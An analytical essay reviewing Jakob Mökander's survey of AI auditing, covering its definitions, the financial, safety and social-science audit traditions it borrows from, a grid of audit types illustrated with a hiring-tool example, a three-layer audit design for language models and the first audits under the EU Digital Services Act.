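# Jakob Mökander's survey of legal, ethical and technical approaches to AI auditing

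## The survey, its author and the older kinds of audit it draws on

An AI audit is a structured, independent check of whether an AI system, or the organisation that builds or uses it, meets a predefined standard, such as a law, a technical specification or a list of ethics principles. New York City's Local Law 144 of 2021 bars employers from using AI to inform hiring or promotion decisions unless an independent auditor has checked the system for bias within the previous year. Firms such as Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC sell AI audits as "assurance", which means giving others well-founded confidence in a system or a company. Academics also audit AI, often without asking the company first.

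People use the word "auditing" for rather different activities. Jakob Mökander's *Auditing of AI* tries to map these activities and argues that the people doing them should join forces. The journal *Digital Society* published it in November 2023 as article 49 of its second volume, and a preprint went up on arXiv in July 2024. It is a literature review that also serves as an editorial introducing a collection of six papers on the subject, and it contains no new data. Mökander calls the literature "at once scarce and rich" because few researchers had studied AI auditing directly, and fewer still empirically, but the topic touches almost everything people have written about governing AI, from software testing to discrimination law.

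Mökander earned his doctorate at the Oxford Internet Institute with a thesis on audits against voluntary ethics principles, *Ethics-Based Auditing of Automated Decision-Making Systems* (2023). Its literature review uses nearly the same headings as the survey. He then joined the Tony Blair Institute, a policy organisation founded by the former British prime minister. He was its Director of Science and Technology Policy when he gave evidence to the House of Lords Science and Technology Committee, in *Financing and Scaling UK science and technology* (2025), and he co-wrote the institute's report *Sovereignty in the Age of AI* (2026).

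### How the survey defines an audit

Mökander defines AI auditing by its function and by its method. In function, an audit is a governance mechanism that different parties can use for different purposes. A regulator can use one to check whether a system meets a legal standard, a company can use one to find risks in its own product, and outsiders can use the results to decide how far to deal with that company. In method, an audit is a structured process for assessing whether an entity's past or present behaviour is consistent with "predefined standards, regulations or norms". The entity may be a person, an organisation, a technical system or some combination of these.

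The two most important conditions in this definition are a baseline and operational independence. The baseline is the standard the auditor checks against. An engineer who plays with a chatbot to see what goes wrong is testing it, but this is not an audit unless somebody has already settled what counts as wrong. Operational independence means that the auditee, the party under audit, must not control the auditor's work. A company's own internal audit department can do the job, provided that the people it examines do not direct it. In his closing recommendations, Mökander goes further than his definition and asks for auditors from outside the company.

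Mökander's definition is broad enough to cover both an experiment on a system's outputs and a review of how a company manages its engineers. He still insists on having one because, if nobody agrees on what an audit is, a company's claim that its system "has been audited" is nearly impossible to check and may do harm by reassuring people who should stay worried. To settle what the word should mean, he draws on three professions and disciplines that used it before AI researchers did.

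### Financial audits

The word "audit" comes from the Latin *auditus*, a hearing, and in Roman times it referred to official examinations of oral accounts. Medieval auditors checked the honesty of people who handled public or private money. Mökander starts the modern history with Britain's Joint Stock Companies Act of 1844, under which company directors had to give their investors accounts that an auditor had checked. By then, professional managers ran large industrial companies for shareholders, who needed a way to hold the managers to account. The first public accountancy bodies, which certified independent auditors, appeared shortly afterwards.

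Auditors at first compared past transactions with a baseline. In the 1980s many turned to risk-based auditing, in which the auditor examines how an organisation works in order to catch problems before they occur, and also advises management on how to improve. The change made auditors more useful to their clients but their role less clear, since a person who advises a company on its processes may later have to judge them. AI auditors inherit both the backward-looking check and the forward-looking review, along with this conflict between advising and judging.

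Mökander takes two ideas from the accounting scholar Michael Power, whose book *The Audit Society* appeared in 1997. The first is that a financial audit is a "ritual of verification". Power argues that auditors do look into possible fraud, but their main function is to produce comfort. Investors relax because a qualified outsider has followed a recognised procedure. Mökander draws the hopeful lesson that, although nobody can remove every risk from an AI system, a regular and visible procedure may still let parties with competing interests trust one another.

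Power's phrase also has a gloomier reading, which seems to me more natural for anyone who has to rely on an audit.

If audits serve to provide comfort, a ritual can provide it however poor the checking was, and investors have little means of judging the quality of the checks.

The second idea is that an audit requires the auditor to be independent of the auditee, yet works best when the two cooperate. Financial firms manage this tension with the "three lines of defence" model. As Mökander describes it, management, internal auditors and external auditors have separate duties, but all work to keep the organisation in line with its stakeholders' interests. (Internal auditors usually define the lines differently, as operational managers, risk and compliance staff, and internal audit, with the external auditor outside the three.) Under either definition, the organisation does not rely on a single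 check. Mökander cites research suggesting that AI companies could adopt the same model.

### Safety audits

Safety audits go back to the factories of nineteenth-century Britain, where injury and death at work were common. Workers formed unions and demanded better conditions, and workplace safety audits became one way to hold employers to account. Auditors now inspect food production and airline operations too. Mökander borrows a definition from two safety specialists, Allford and Carson, in which an auditor compares what a business does with what it says it does and with what the law says it should do. An auditor can make the same comparisons for an AI company that has published principles and legal duties.

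Mökander takes several lessons from safety auditing. Safety auditors use both checklists and interviews, because each picks up things the other misses. They also closely examine an organisation's culture. The engineer Nancy Leveson found that most accidents with engineered systems come from flawed requirements or from how people handle the system, and relatively few from a broken component, so an auditor who examined only the machine would miss most of the causes. This is a reason for AI auditors to examine the developers and the deploying organisation as well as the model.

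The most pointed lesson Mökander draws is that "no audit is stronger than the institutions backing it." Safety auditors belong to, or hold certificates from, bodies such as the British Safety Council or the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration, and in 2023 he saw no equally rigorous institutions behind AI auditors. In its *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap*, Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology has since undertaken to support an AI assurance profession. Computer Weekly's *UK government launches AI Assurance Stakeholder Consortium* describes the group that will draw up a skills framework and a code of ethics. The code will be voluntary, so it will provide weaker backing than factory inspections have.

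Safety audits can also fail when auditors and staff treat the checklist as the goal. The audit then wastes money and, worse, creates a false sense of security that can make an accident more likely. This is a harmful form of the comfort Power describes, and in a chemical plant or a kitchen it can lead to deaths.

### Audit studies in the social sciences

In the social sciences, an audit study is a field experiment in which the researcher randomly varies a characteristic of otherwise similar people and measures how others treat them in real settings. Researchers have run such studies since the 1950s, mostly to detect discrimination, which people seldom admit to in a survey or interview and may not notice in themselves.

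Mökander's example is an experiment that the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan published in 2004. They answered real job advertisements across a wide range of sectors with fictitious résumés, sending similar ones under white-sounding names, such as Emily and Greg, or black-sounding names, such as Lakisha and Jamal. Because the researchers varied the names, a systematic difference in the replies had to come from how employers reacted to them. Résumés with white-sounding names were 50% more likely to bring a callback, with about one callback for every ten résumés sent, compared with one for about every fifteen under black-sounding names.

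The method is easy to apply to software. A researcher can feed an AI system inputs that differ in one respect and compare the outputs, without access to the code or the owner's permission. Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru did something close to this in 2018, when they showed that commercial systems for classifying faces by gender were much more accurate for lighter-skinned men than for darker-skinned women.

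The résumé study fits Mökander's own definition a little loosely, though. In a financial audit, the baseline is an explicit rule that both sides know in advance. In the résumé study, it is an unstated norm of equal treatment, and the employers never learn that anyone is checking them. The experiment measures a pattern across many employers but does not establish whether any one of them violated the norm.

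These audits differ even more in purpose than in method. Mökander links audit studies to activist research, whose practitioners want to provoke change by exposing inequality and tend to work as adversaries of the people they study. A professional auditor hired by a company is meant to provide comfort. The client therefore welcomes a clean result, while activist research has its effect when it finds a problem. Mökander speaks of "deep tensions" between these motives and finds them again among AI auditors. These tensions matter for his hope of combining the approaches, because auditors who share a technique can still disagree about who should see the findings, how soon, and what should happen next.

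### Why demand for AI audits is growing

Societies set up audits when some group wants information or reassurance about how others behave. Investors wanted it in 1844, and workers wanted it in the factories. Mökander sees pressure for AI audits from two directions.

Governments push for AI auditing from above. By the time Mökander wrote, Canada had issued a directive on automated decisions, Singapore had published guidelines, the US Congress was considering an Algorithmic Accountability Act, and the European Union was working on its AI Act. Governments need some way to establish what companies are doing under such rules, and audits offer one. Mökander argues that investors want to protect their money, whereas governments act partly to protect their own legitimacy, which depends on being seen to solve social problems. He is not quite consistent about the EU law. His introduction limits compulsory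 third-party assessment to specific high-risk systems, but a later passage reads as if it applied to high-risk systems in general. The narrower statement is right, because the providers of many high-risk systems may assess themselves.

Companies also have their own reasons to want AI audits. Mökander separates two questions a company might want an auditor to answer: whether it built the system right, and whether it built the right system. He illustrates the first with a case from the writer Cathy O'Neil. A woman with a competitive CV could not find work because a data-scraping program had confused her with someone who shared her name and postcode and had an alleged criminal offence on file. Everyone involved, including the employers, would have gained from a correct record, so a company had good reason to welcome an auditor who found the error.

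His example for the second question is Clearview AI, a facial recognition company that took billions of images from social media without users' consent. It faced a public backlash in 2020, and a later settlement barred it from selling its technology to private companies in the United States. Audits most clearly serve a company's interests when the fault is accidental, so his argument is weaker here. Clearview's product depended on the scraping, and an auditor who objected to it would have told managers something they already knew.

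One piece of evidence for the business case is wrong as printed. To show that early repairs are cheaper, Mökander cites Dawson and colleagues (2010) for an estimate that a bug in an AI system can cost up to 15 times more to fix if found in testing rather than in deployment. Testing comes before deployment, so the estimate as worded would make early repairs more expensive, which contradicts his point. The title of the cited article also concerns software assurance for the US Department of Defense and does not mention AI.

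Swapping the two phases would probably not fix the sentence. The number 15 has a long history in software engineering, which Laurent Bossavit, who investigates the evidence behind popular claims in the field, traced in his notes *Rubric*. The usual claim is that an error costs 1 unit to correct during design, 6.5 just before testing, 15 during testing and between 60 and 100 after release. The factor of 15 therefore compares testing with *design*, and correcting an error after release costs only four to seven times as much as correcting it during testing. Dawson and colleagues' figure may well come from these ratios, though the matching number does not prove it. The ratios come from the notes for a 1981 training course at IBM, and Bossavit could find no study behind them. In a companion note, also titled *Rubric*, he shows that later authors garbled them as they copied from one another.

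*Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?* (2016) includes a check on nine sets of such ratios that an earlier work had presented as the results of studies. Only one was based on actual data, and several came from made-up examples. The software writer Hillel Wayne reviewed the research for his newsletter *Computer Things* (2021) and tentatively concluded that late bugs do tend to cost more, depending on what one means by "late", "bugs" and "cost". So a weak form of the general idea still holds, but the multiplier should be dropped. Mökander's wider argument does not depend on it, because a company that fears lawsuits or bad publicity already has enough reason to look for faults early.

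The strength of the two pressures varies a good deal from place to place. In *Prioritizing AI assurance and civil society engagement following India's AI Impact Summit*, the non-profit Partnership on AI lists regulatory gaps and insufficient market incentives among the obstacles to AI assurance in developing countries. Where regulation and market incentives are both missing, neither governments nor companies push very hard for assurance.

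Mökander acknowledges that governments and technology companies both have an interest in promoting audits, so neither is well placed to judge whether audits work. He assigns that job to academic researchers, but his own career shows that academics are not wholly independent of these interests either. The drug company AstraZeneca funded his doctorate, and his thesis's main case study is an ethics audit of AstraZeneca, which he observed over twelve months. Mökander discloses the arrangement in the thesis, and it gave him a view of a working audit that few outsiders get. Some of the best evidence on corporate audits therefore exists because a company under audit chose to let a researcher observe it.

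## How the survey sorts AI audits

Mökander sorts AI audits by what the auditor examines and by the baseline the auditor uses. He then sorts the literature by whether its writers call for audits, develop tools for them, carry them out, or study whether they work. Combining the two ways of sorting audits gives a grid of six kinds. Mökander does not draw this grid, but it makes it easier to see where his scheme is useful and where it works less well. An invented example can illustrate the six kinds: a company sells a tool that reads job applications and picks the people a recruiter should interview.

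### Narrow and broad audits

In a narrow audit, the auditor feeds inputs to an AI system and assesses its outputs. Ulloa and colleagues, for instance, audited search engines in 2019 with virtual agents, which are programs that imitate people searching the web. Researchers can use them to compare the results that different simulated users receive and to track how the results change over time. An auditor of the screening tool could send it invented applications that differ only in the applicant's sex, much as in the résumé experiment of 2004.

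In a broad audit, the auditor examines how an organisation designs, tests and manages its AI systems. Mökander cites Jager and Westhoek (2023), who studied how technology providers test image recognition algorithms. They want auditors to examine the data and the development methods as well as the algorithm. In a broad audit of the screening tool, the auditor would ask where the training data came from, what the developers tested before release, and who monitors the tool once employers use it.

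A narrow audit can show that the tool picks fewer women than men, but usually not why. A broad audit may find the cause, for example that the developers trained the tool on past hires at firms that employed few women, and nobody checked. But an auditor who looked only at the company's procedures could approve them all and never learn that the tool picks fewer women than men, because careful developers can still build faulty software.

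The methods also need different access. A broad auditor needs documents and interviews, so the company has to cooperate. A narrow auditor can often work without the company's permission, which Mökander counts as the method's main advantage. How far this advantage holds depends on the system. Anybody can query a search engine, but outsiders can reach a hiring tool only through an employer's application form, and the employer keeps the records of whom it selected. An outsider could send in fake applications but could not tell how real applicants fared.

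Mökander also borrows three types of audit from Brent Mittelstadt's 2016 work on algorithm audits. A functionality audit looks at the rationale behind a system's decisions. A code audit examines the source code. An impact audit investigates what effects the outputs have and how severe and common they are. Mökander calls the three types complementary but does not explain how they relate to narrow and broad audits.

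### Technical, legal and ethics-based audits

Technical audits measure properties such as accuracy, robustness and safety against a specification. Mökander distinguishes audits done before deployment (*ex ante*) from those done while a system is in use (*ex post*). Testing the screening tool before launch could catch a fault before anyone misses out on an interview because of it. Monitoring it afterwards could catch faults that appear only when the inputs change, for example when applicants start writing their CVs with chatbots.

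Legal audits check whether a system's design and use comply with laws such as those on data protection or discrimination. Mökander's examples include an audit by Silva and colleagues (2020), which he says found that Facebook's ad delivery algorithm violated political advertising laws.

Ethics-based audits use voluntary principles that go beyond what the law requires. The principles may be the company's own, as in AstraZeneca's audit, or come from a body such as the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. The auditor may work with the company to provide assurance (a collaborative audit), or outsiders may try to expose harm without access to the source code (an adversarial audit).

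Mökander introduces the distinction between audits before and after launch under technical audits, and the one between collaborative and adversarial audits under ethics-based audits, but both apply to other types of audit too. A campaign group can test a hiring tool against discrimination law without asking permission, and a company can check a system against its ethics principles before or after launch.

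### The screening tool in all six cells

The tool's auditor could do any of the following.

| | Technical baseline | Legal baseline | Ethics baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Narrow** | Run CVs that experts have already rated through the tool, and count the qualified people it rejects. | Compare the rates at which the tool selects men and women, as evidence under discrimination law. | Change only the university's name on a CV, to test a pledge that prestige will not count. |
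| **Broad** | Check that the developers tested every new version as their specification requires. | Check that the company keeps the records and does the reviews that the law requires. | Ask recruiters whether they really can overrule the tool, as the company's principles promise. |

For the narrow legal cell, suppose 200 men and 200 women apply, and the tool selects 100 men and 70 women. The selection rates are 50% for men and 35% for women, so the ratio of the women's rate to the men's is 35% / 50% = 0.70.

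US federal agencies adopted a rule of thumb for such ratios in 1978. They would generally treat a selection rate below four-fifths (0.80) of the most successful group's rate as evidence of "adverse impact", which means that a seemingly neutral procedure disadvantages one group. The tool fails this test because its ratio is 0.70. It would have passed if it had selected ten more women, because 80 out of 200 is 40%, which is four-fifths of 50%.

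Failing the four-fifths rule does not alone prove unlawful discrimination. One reason is that the ratio does not depend on the number of applicants. If the tool had selected 10 of 20 men and 7 of 20 women, the ratio would still be 0.70, but chance alone would produce a gap at least that large, in either direction, about four times in ten. With 200 applicants of each sex, as in the original example, it would do so only about three times in a thousand, so chance is a poor explanation there.

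A real gap may still be lawful. Under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the main US law against discrimination at work, an employer can defend a practice with unequal effects by showing that it is job-related and consistent with business necessity. The person suing can still win by showing that the employer refused to adopt a workable alternative with less unequal effects. An employer that passes the test could still be liable for rejecting a particular woman because of her sex.

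The same outputs can pass or fail an audit depending on the baseline. If a panel of experts had rated exactly those 100 men and 70 women as qualified, the tool would have made no errors. It would pass any accuracy test in the technical cell but still fail the four-fifths rule. A lawyer would then ask what the panel meant by "qualified" and whether the job requires it.

Hasan, Brown and colleagues discuss a similar screening tool in *Algorithmic Bias and Risk Assessments* and recommend comparing error rates as well as rankings. They would be particularly concerned if the tool ranked strong applications low, which they call a false negative, at a much higher rate for people of colour. They would also test how the tool ranks equally qualified people from different groups. They prefer to use real CVs labelled with applicants' self-reported race and gender, but small companies often cannot get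 these and must use synthetic data.

Their example also shows how easily an audit can move from one column of the grid to another. A school's name on a CV can act as a proxy for race, gender or social class, so the university test in the ethics cell might produce evidence for a discrimination case. Mökander admits that the boundaries between the three baselines are "often blurry" and suggests treating them as a continuum. He points out that legal auditors use technical methods to gather evidence, and that a system usually has to be lawful and robust before anyone will call it ethical.

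Ethics audits may be narrower in practice than Mökander suggests. *The emergence of artificial intelligence ethics auditing*, an interview study of 34 people in seven countries, found that ethics audits in private companies focus on bias, privacy and explainability and leave out other principles. These three are the parts of ethics that look most like technical specifications, so many ethics audits probably resemble technical audits more than the table suggests. They may miss problems such as a recruiter being unable to overrule a hiring tool.

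### Four kinds of writing about audits

Mökander's third classification covers the literature on AI auditing. Many writers call for audits, often in short commentaries. They mostly argue that structured, independent checks are a pragmatic way to manage the risks of AI.

Some researchers develop methods for auditing AI. Scholars of organisations and systems engineers tend to write procedures that set out the steps of an audit and who is responsible for each. Computer scientists and social scientists tend to build tools for particular tasks, such as detecting bias or documenting a dataset.

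Researchers from many fields carry out audits. The economist Songül Tolan (2019) audited systems that courts use to predict reoffending and found, according to Mökander, that they discriminated against men and against people of certain nationalities. Alicia DeVos and colleagues (2022) had ordinary users examine AI systems, and the users noticed harmful behaviour that formal testing had missed.

The smallest group studies whether auditing works. In 2023, Mökander found that it consisted mostly of theoretical critiques, such as Mona Sloane's argument that existing audits were toothless and might make harmful systems look legitimate. The interview study has since added some empirical evidence about how auditors work, but it did not measure whether their audits improved any system. The audits provide little evidence of this either, since the study found that they tend to lack any measure of success.

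### The six papers of the collection

Hasan and colleagues describe two checks they carried out for clients. In an ethical risk assessment, they list the people a system could harm, estimate how likely and how severe each harm is, and compare these harms with those of doing the job without AI. They then test the system for bias, using that list to decide what to look for. The work belongs in the ethics column, and Mökander presents it as a "broad" check joined to a "narrow" one. The bias test is narrow in his sense, but the risk assessment is broad in a different sense, because it looks widely for harms, whereas his broad auditors ask whether a company manages its systems adequately.

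Hasan and colleagues disclose that they did this work for BABL AI, a consultancy. They couldn't describe real cases because of client confidentiality, so readers have to trust that the invented examples match what the team saw.

In *Lessons Learned from Assessing Trustworthy AI in Practice*, Vetter, Amann and colleagues (2023) reflect on Z-Inspection, a procedure for collaborative, ethics-based assessments. A team of experts from different fields works through scenarios of how people will use a system, looks for ethical conflicts, asks for evidence behind the owners' claims, and recommends changes. The team uses voluntary EU guidelines as its baseline. It had assessed five systems: four in healthcare, including one that detects cardiac arrest during emergency calls, and one that monitors heather fields from satellite images. Z-Inspection is mostly broad auditing, although the experts also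 examine the technology.

DRESS-eAI, the subject of another paper, is also a collaborative procedure with an ethics baseline. Its six phases run from defining the problem to reviewing the result and follow an international standard for risk management. Staff from several departments answer surveys and meet in workshops to imagine what could go wrong. DRESS-eAI is in the broad row, and in the third classification it counts as a work that develops a procedure.

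A paper on continuous auditing covers software that checks an AI system automatically and almost in real time, so that the auditor does not depend on a snapshot that may soon be out of date. The researchers scored 35 existing tools and frameworks on six criteria, and only seven met at least five of them. Mökander files the paper under technical approaches, although the researchers mainly emphasize ethical issues and potential harm.

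The collection's legal paper is about railways. European rules require proof that a safety system works as specified, but developers cannot explain a neural network's decisions well enough to provide that proof. The paper's two lawyers consider accepting the results of extensive test runs instead. They stop short of recommending this for the most safety-critical functions, and suggest first using obstacle detection on trains that still have staff on board. Mökander describes the proposal as an audit of processes rather than capabilities. This is hard to reconcile with his own definitions, under which testing a system extensively and checking what it does is narrow auditing.

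The last paper, on the "self-synchronisation" of ethics principles, has no cell in the grid. It is about where the ethics baseline comes from. Its two authors argue that the many lists of AI principles are becoming more alike without anyone requiring it, and that audits can help this happen. Their case study is an audit scheme run by ForHumanity, a non-profit to which they disclose they both belong.

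None of the six papers reports an adversarial audit. Mökander cites many in his review, but the collection comes almost entirely from people who work with companies or write rules for them.

### How well the map works

Mökander's survey sorts AI audits by method and purpose, which is an improvement on the division by academic discipline that its title suggests. A computer scientist who tests a hiring tool against discrimination law is doing a legal audit, and a lawyer who reviews the same tool against the company's own principles is doing an ethics-based one. When someone announces that a system has passed an audit, this classification suggests asking what the auditor looked at and what they checked it against.

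Mökander's labels are less consistent than the idea behind them. He calls narrow audits "technology-oriented" in his introduction and "impact-oriented" in his fourth section, where he has just defined an impact audit as something else. The difference between technology and impact matters for the screening tool, which outputs a list of names. Its impact depends on whether recruiters follow the list and on what happens to the people they turn away, and a narrow auditor may never examine either.

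Some audits fit neither the narrow nor the broad category. Reading source code, for example, involves neither testing outputs nor reviewing management. Datasets seem to belong to both categories, since Mökander lists studies of dataset completeness among narrow audits, while Jager and Westhoek, whom he quotes to explain broad audits, include the data in theirs. He also classifies a study of how recommender systems affect users as broad, though by his own description it has little to do with how a company runs itself.

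A more serious problem is that Mökander makes operational independence a condition of any audit, but half of the work in his collection may not meet it. Hasan and colleagues reserve the word "audit" for an independent check made on behalf of someone other than the organisation, and they call their own work "assessments" because it serves the client. The team behind DRESS-eAI likewise warns against confusing risk management with auditing. Vetter and colleagues take no payment and screen for conflicts of interest, but they describe all five of their cases as self-assessments made together with the systems' owners.

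The grid also assumes that there is one system and one company to examine. If the screening tool runs on another firm's language model, an auditor has to decide whose outputs and whose management to examine. *Auditing LLMs*, which Mökander wrote with three colleagues, handles this better by separating audits of the company that makes the language model, the model itself before release, and the applications others build on it. The firm that trained the model could then be responsible for a fault in it, while the employer would still have to answer for using the screening tool to choose whom to interview.

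## Whether the different approaches are coming together

Mökander writes that research on narrow AI audits and research on broad ones "seldom have dialogue with each other". He does not report that the approaches have merged, but he wants auditors to link the existing tools into structured, independent procedures.

Mökander reports convergence only among ethics guidelines, which differ in wording but settle on a small set of shared principles. This is of limited help to auditors, because people who agree on a principle can still disagree on how to test for it. For example, one definition of fairness requires a hiring tool to select men and women at the same rate, while another requires that a particular woman would have got the same result had she been a man. Mökander, Schuett and colleagues acknowledge in *Auditing large language models* (2023) that such definitions can be incompatible and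 that choosing between them is a value judgement.

### The argument for combining audits

Mökander concludes that the approaches complement each other and that auditors should use them together, because each relies on another or fills a gap in it. A narrow audit can detect that a system behaves badly, and a broad audit can trace the behaviour to its source, such as gaps in the training data or careless testing. Legal auditors need technical evidence of what a system does, and a system often has to be technically sound and legal before it can be called ethical.

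*The argument for holistic AI audits*, an article on the OECD's AI policy website, describes a trick that an auditor with only one method would miss. An employer whose screening tool fails the four-fifths rule could lower the pass mark for women until the tool passes. An auditor who compares only the outputs would then find nothing wrong. But the US Civil Rights Act of 1991 forbids employers to adjust scores by sex or race, and the auditor would discover the adjustment only by asking how the employer produced those outputs. The example is sound, although the article's diagram of the audit process comes from Holistic AI, a company that sells audits and would gain from demand for bigger ones.

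The example shows that somebody should collect both kinds of evidence, but not that the same auditor should do so or that both belong in one procedure. Mökander says that narrow testing "can (and should) be integrated into broader auditing procedures", but he does not discuss a drawback of doing this. Once a narrow test is part of a broad audit, the company has agreed to it, knows it is coming and may have a say in what happens to the results.

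### The case for outside auditors

People can use the same method for opposite ends, so a shared method does not mean that the approaches are coming together. Mökander treats *Auditing Algorithms* (2014), by Christian Sandvig and colleagues, as the start of the academic literature, and he also uses these researchers as his example of adversarial auditing.

Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Outsider Oversight*, argue that auditors need this distance from the companies they audit. Academics, journalists and campaigners uncovered many of the most striking cases of algorithmic harm, and their findings led to lawsuits, congressional hearings and product recalls. People the company employs or pays are in a weaker position. By Raji and colleagues' account, Google dismissed researchers on its AI team and blocked them from publishing criticism of large language models, which turned out to be central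 to its product plans. Facebook reportedly suppressed its researchers' warnings about bias and misinformation. Hired consultants can have similar trouble when the client controls publication, and they cite the consultancy ORCAA's audit for HireVue, which makes hiring software.

A company can also borrow its critics' methods. Clearview AI claimed to be 100% accurate across all demographic groups according to a method from the American Civil Liberties Union, a campaigning organisation. The claim did not address the main complaint against Clearview, which was about how it got its photographs. Combining methods would not stop companies from making such claims and might make it easier. Mökander cites a paper by Sasha Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini when he warns about audit claims that nobody can check.

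Outsiders can improve official audits without becoming part of them. For years, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested facial recognition systems without measuring how they performed for different groups. After Buolamwini and Gebru's 2018 study drew attention to the problem, the institute found that some people, including Asian and African American people, were up to 100 times more likely than white men to be misidentified.

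Mökander can reasonably reply that he never asks one auditor to do everything. Campaigners could keep testing products from outside while professional auditors examine the company from inside. He can add that outsiders lack the access a broad audit needs, which is a good answer to anyone who would rely on adversarial audits alone.

It is less convincing on the problem of dependence. An auditor who needs the company's permission, and perhaps a contract for next year, has a reason to be lenient. Raji and colleagues surveyed audit systems in fields such as finance, health and environmental protection, and found that all of them gave auditors some way to see confidential information. A law could do the same for AI auditors, so that their access wouldn't depend on the company's goodwill.

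### A combined audit for language models

In 2023, Mökander and colleagues set out a combined, three-layer procedure for auditing a language model's developer, the model itself and the products built on it. Older methods suit such models poorly because companies often build products for purposes the developer never foresaw.

| | Governance audit | Model audit | Application audit |
|---|---|---|---|
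| **What the auditor examines** | How the developer manages risk and who is responsible for what | The model's abilities and weaknesses, and its training data | A product's purpose and its effects on people |
| **When** | Before release | After initial training, before release | Before launch and continuously afterwards |
| **Access needed** | Staff, premises, documents and training data | The model and its training data | Often just the product and public information |
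| **Main readers** | The developer's managers and directors | The developer and companies that build on the model | The public, at least in summary |

Governance auditors also compile a dated record of how the developer built the model, including its intended uses. Model auditors assess performance, robustness, truthfulness and security (here, how hard it is to extract personal details from the training data). To test truthfulness, they might use TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions from 38 fields, though according to the paper a good score does not show that the model is truthful about any specialised subject. Application auditors check that a product is lawful, ethical and within the model's intended uses, and then track its effects on people.

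Audit results have to pass between the layers. Suppose the screening tool runs on a language model, and the model's auditor finds that the model underrates people who have taken time off work. The tool's auditor reads the report on the model, checks whether the toolmaker has allowed for the weakness, and monitors whom the tool rejects. The monitoring records go back to the model's developer, who should use them to improve the model and update its documentation. Governance auditors check that the developer has a process for doing this.

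The design combines narrow and broad audits and allows technical, legal and ethical baselines, but it leaves out adversarial audits. Mökander and colleagues require auditors from outside the company, but they also hold that audits work best when the auditor and the company cooperate. They say previous research has shown this, citing Power's *The Audit Society*. The book is weak evidence that cooperative auditors find more faults in AI systems, because Power wrote it long before anyone audited a language model and he thought audits mainly produce comfort.

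The paper also argues that publishing the results of governance audits stops companies from covering up bad outcomes, but it accepts that these reports usually stay private. The public would then learn the least from the auditors with the most access. Raji and colleagues' worry about who controls publication applies directly to governance audits.

Mökander and colleagues developed the design from a review of 126 documents and more than 20 interviews. They do not report a trial of the whole procedure. Some AI companies were already doing parts of it in 2023, such as attacking their own models to find weaknesses, though not always in a structured or open way. The researchers hoped others would adapt the design and did not expect anyone to adopt it wholesale.

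They admit several limits. A measure of truthfulness, for example, may not capture what people mean by the word. They also don't settle who should do the audits. They compare private firms, government agencies, industry bodies, non-profits and international organisations, and warn that private firms might collude with clients whose business they need. Some harms, such as translators losing their work, do not come from a fault that an auditor could find. Governance audits are practical only while few organisations can train such models.

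### What auditors did under the Digital Services Act

Audits under the European Union's Digital Services Act show what auditors do when the law gives them access. Online platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU must pay for an independent audit every year and give the auditor the relevant data. *The argument for holistic AI audits*, written before the first reports came out, classes these as governance audits and contrasts them with the bias audits that New York City requires, which examine only outputs. But the law's detailed rules also let auditors use experiments and other tests, including tests of algorithms, so an auditor could combine broad and narrow methods much as Mökander proposes.

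The first auditors did so only a little. Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Checkbox*, studied four reports from the first round, which the platforms published in late 2024. The accounting firm EY audited YouTube, Facebook and Instagram, and KPMG audited TikTok. One rule requires platforms to let users change how content is recommended to them. For YouTube, EY ran a narrow test, comparing the recommendations before and after a user changed the settings. For Facebook and Instagram, it checked that users could find and change the settings. KPMG said it could not get enough evidence to tell whether TikTok's settings had worked throughout the period.

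Another rule bans platforms from showing ads based on profiling to users they know "with reasonable certainty" to be minors. EY applied two different tests to this rule in the same year. For YouTube, it said it had validated how the platform sorts minors from adults, but it published no accuracy figures. For Meta's platforms, it took "reasonable certainty" to mean the age the user had given.

KPMG gave TikTok negative conclusions on points it admitted it could not check, while the other platforms passed despite similar difficulties. This supports Mökander a little, because it shows that a paid auditor will sometimes fail a client. But KPMG failed TikTok for a lack of evidence, not for a harm it had found, and if admitting gaps leads to a worse result, auditors have a reason to be less candid. Solarova and colleagues read only the public versions of the reports. The confidential annexes may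 describe better tests, and later rounds of audits may have improved.

The samples were small too. Sekwenz, Gsenger and colleagues (2025), in *Doing Audits Right?*, quote EY's rule of thumb, which was to check, for example, 25 items when there were more than 250. If a platform mishandled 5% of users' complaints, a random sample of 25 would include none of the mishandled ones about 28% of the time (0.95 to the power of 25). If it mishandled 1%, the sample would include none 78% of the time, though on a platform with a million complaints that would be 10,000 mishandled. An auditor can use samples like this to check whether staff usually follow a procedure, but they are poor at finding rare failures.

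Outsiders have found things that an auditor who relied on a company's documents or explanations would probably miss. Solarova and colleagues cite a study of the reasons TikTok gives for recommending a video. The researchers used accounts that had never posted a comment, yet for 34% of the videos TikTok said that the user had commented on similar ones.

### Who sets the terms

Terzis, Veale and Gaumann (2024), in *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits*, foresaw some of this before the first reports appeared. In one of their three scenarios, "convergence with traditional auditing", the big accounting firms absorb AI testing companies and settle the methods with their clients, while researchers and campaigners have little say. The first round of audits fits this scenario fairly well. EY, Deloitte and KPMG did 13 of the 15 audits that Sekwenz and colleagues list, each covering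 a platform or group of platforms. This shows that the accounting firms' habits are shaping the new audits, though not that the firms have bought up their rivals.

The rules also favour the companies under audit. Each platform proposes the benchmarks for its own audit, and an auditor who wants better ones can say so and still give an opinion that is "positive with comments". A firm that already audits the platform's accounts may also do this audit. Auditors may leave out anything they cannot assess if they explain why, and Terzis and colleagues fear that auditors will use this exception to avoid the hardest social questions.

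Under the Act, outside researchers approved by regulators can request data from platforms to study the risks the platforms pose to society. But the paid auditors can largely decide for themselves whether to use outside information. In the three-layer design, each auditor has to take account of what the others found, whereas the Act has no comparable link between researchers and auditors.

Several recent proposals would bring the two approaches closer together. Solarova and colleagues want auditors to add simulated users to their usual checks of documents and management. Their argument is close to Mökander's but starts from what real auditors failed to check. In their example, automated accounts posing as 14- to 17-year-olds and as 18- to 25-year-olds use a platform for up to an hour a day over 20 days, and the auditor compares how many ads match each account's interests. If the minors' accounts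 do not see significantly fewer matching ads than the adults' accounts, Solarova and colleagues would conclude that the platform is profiling minors. That conclusion would be hasty, because a small or noisy test could miss a real difference, and a platform could show an ad for a game next to a video about games without profiling the user. They acknowledge that simulated users behave unlike real people and that such audits have proved hard to replicate.

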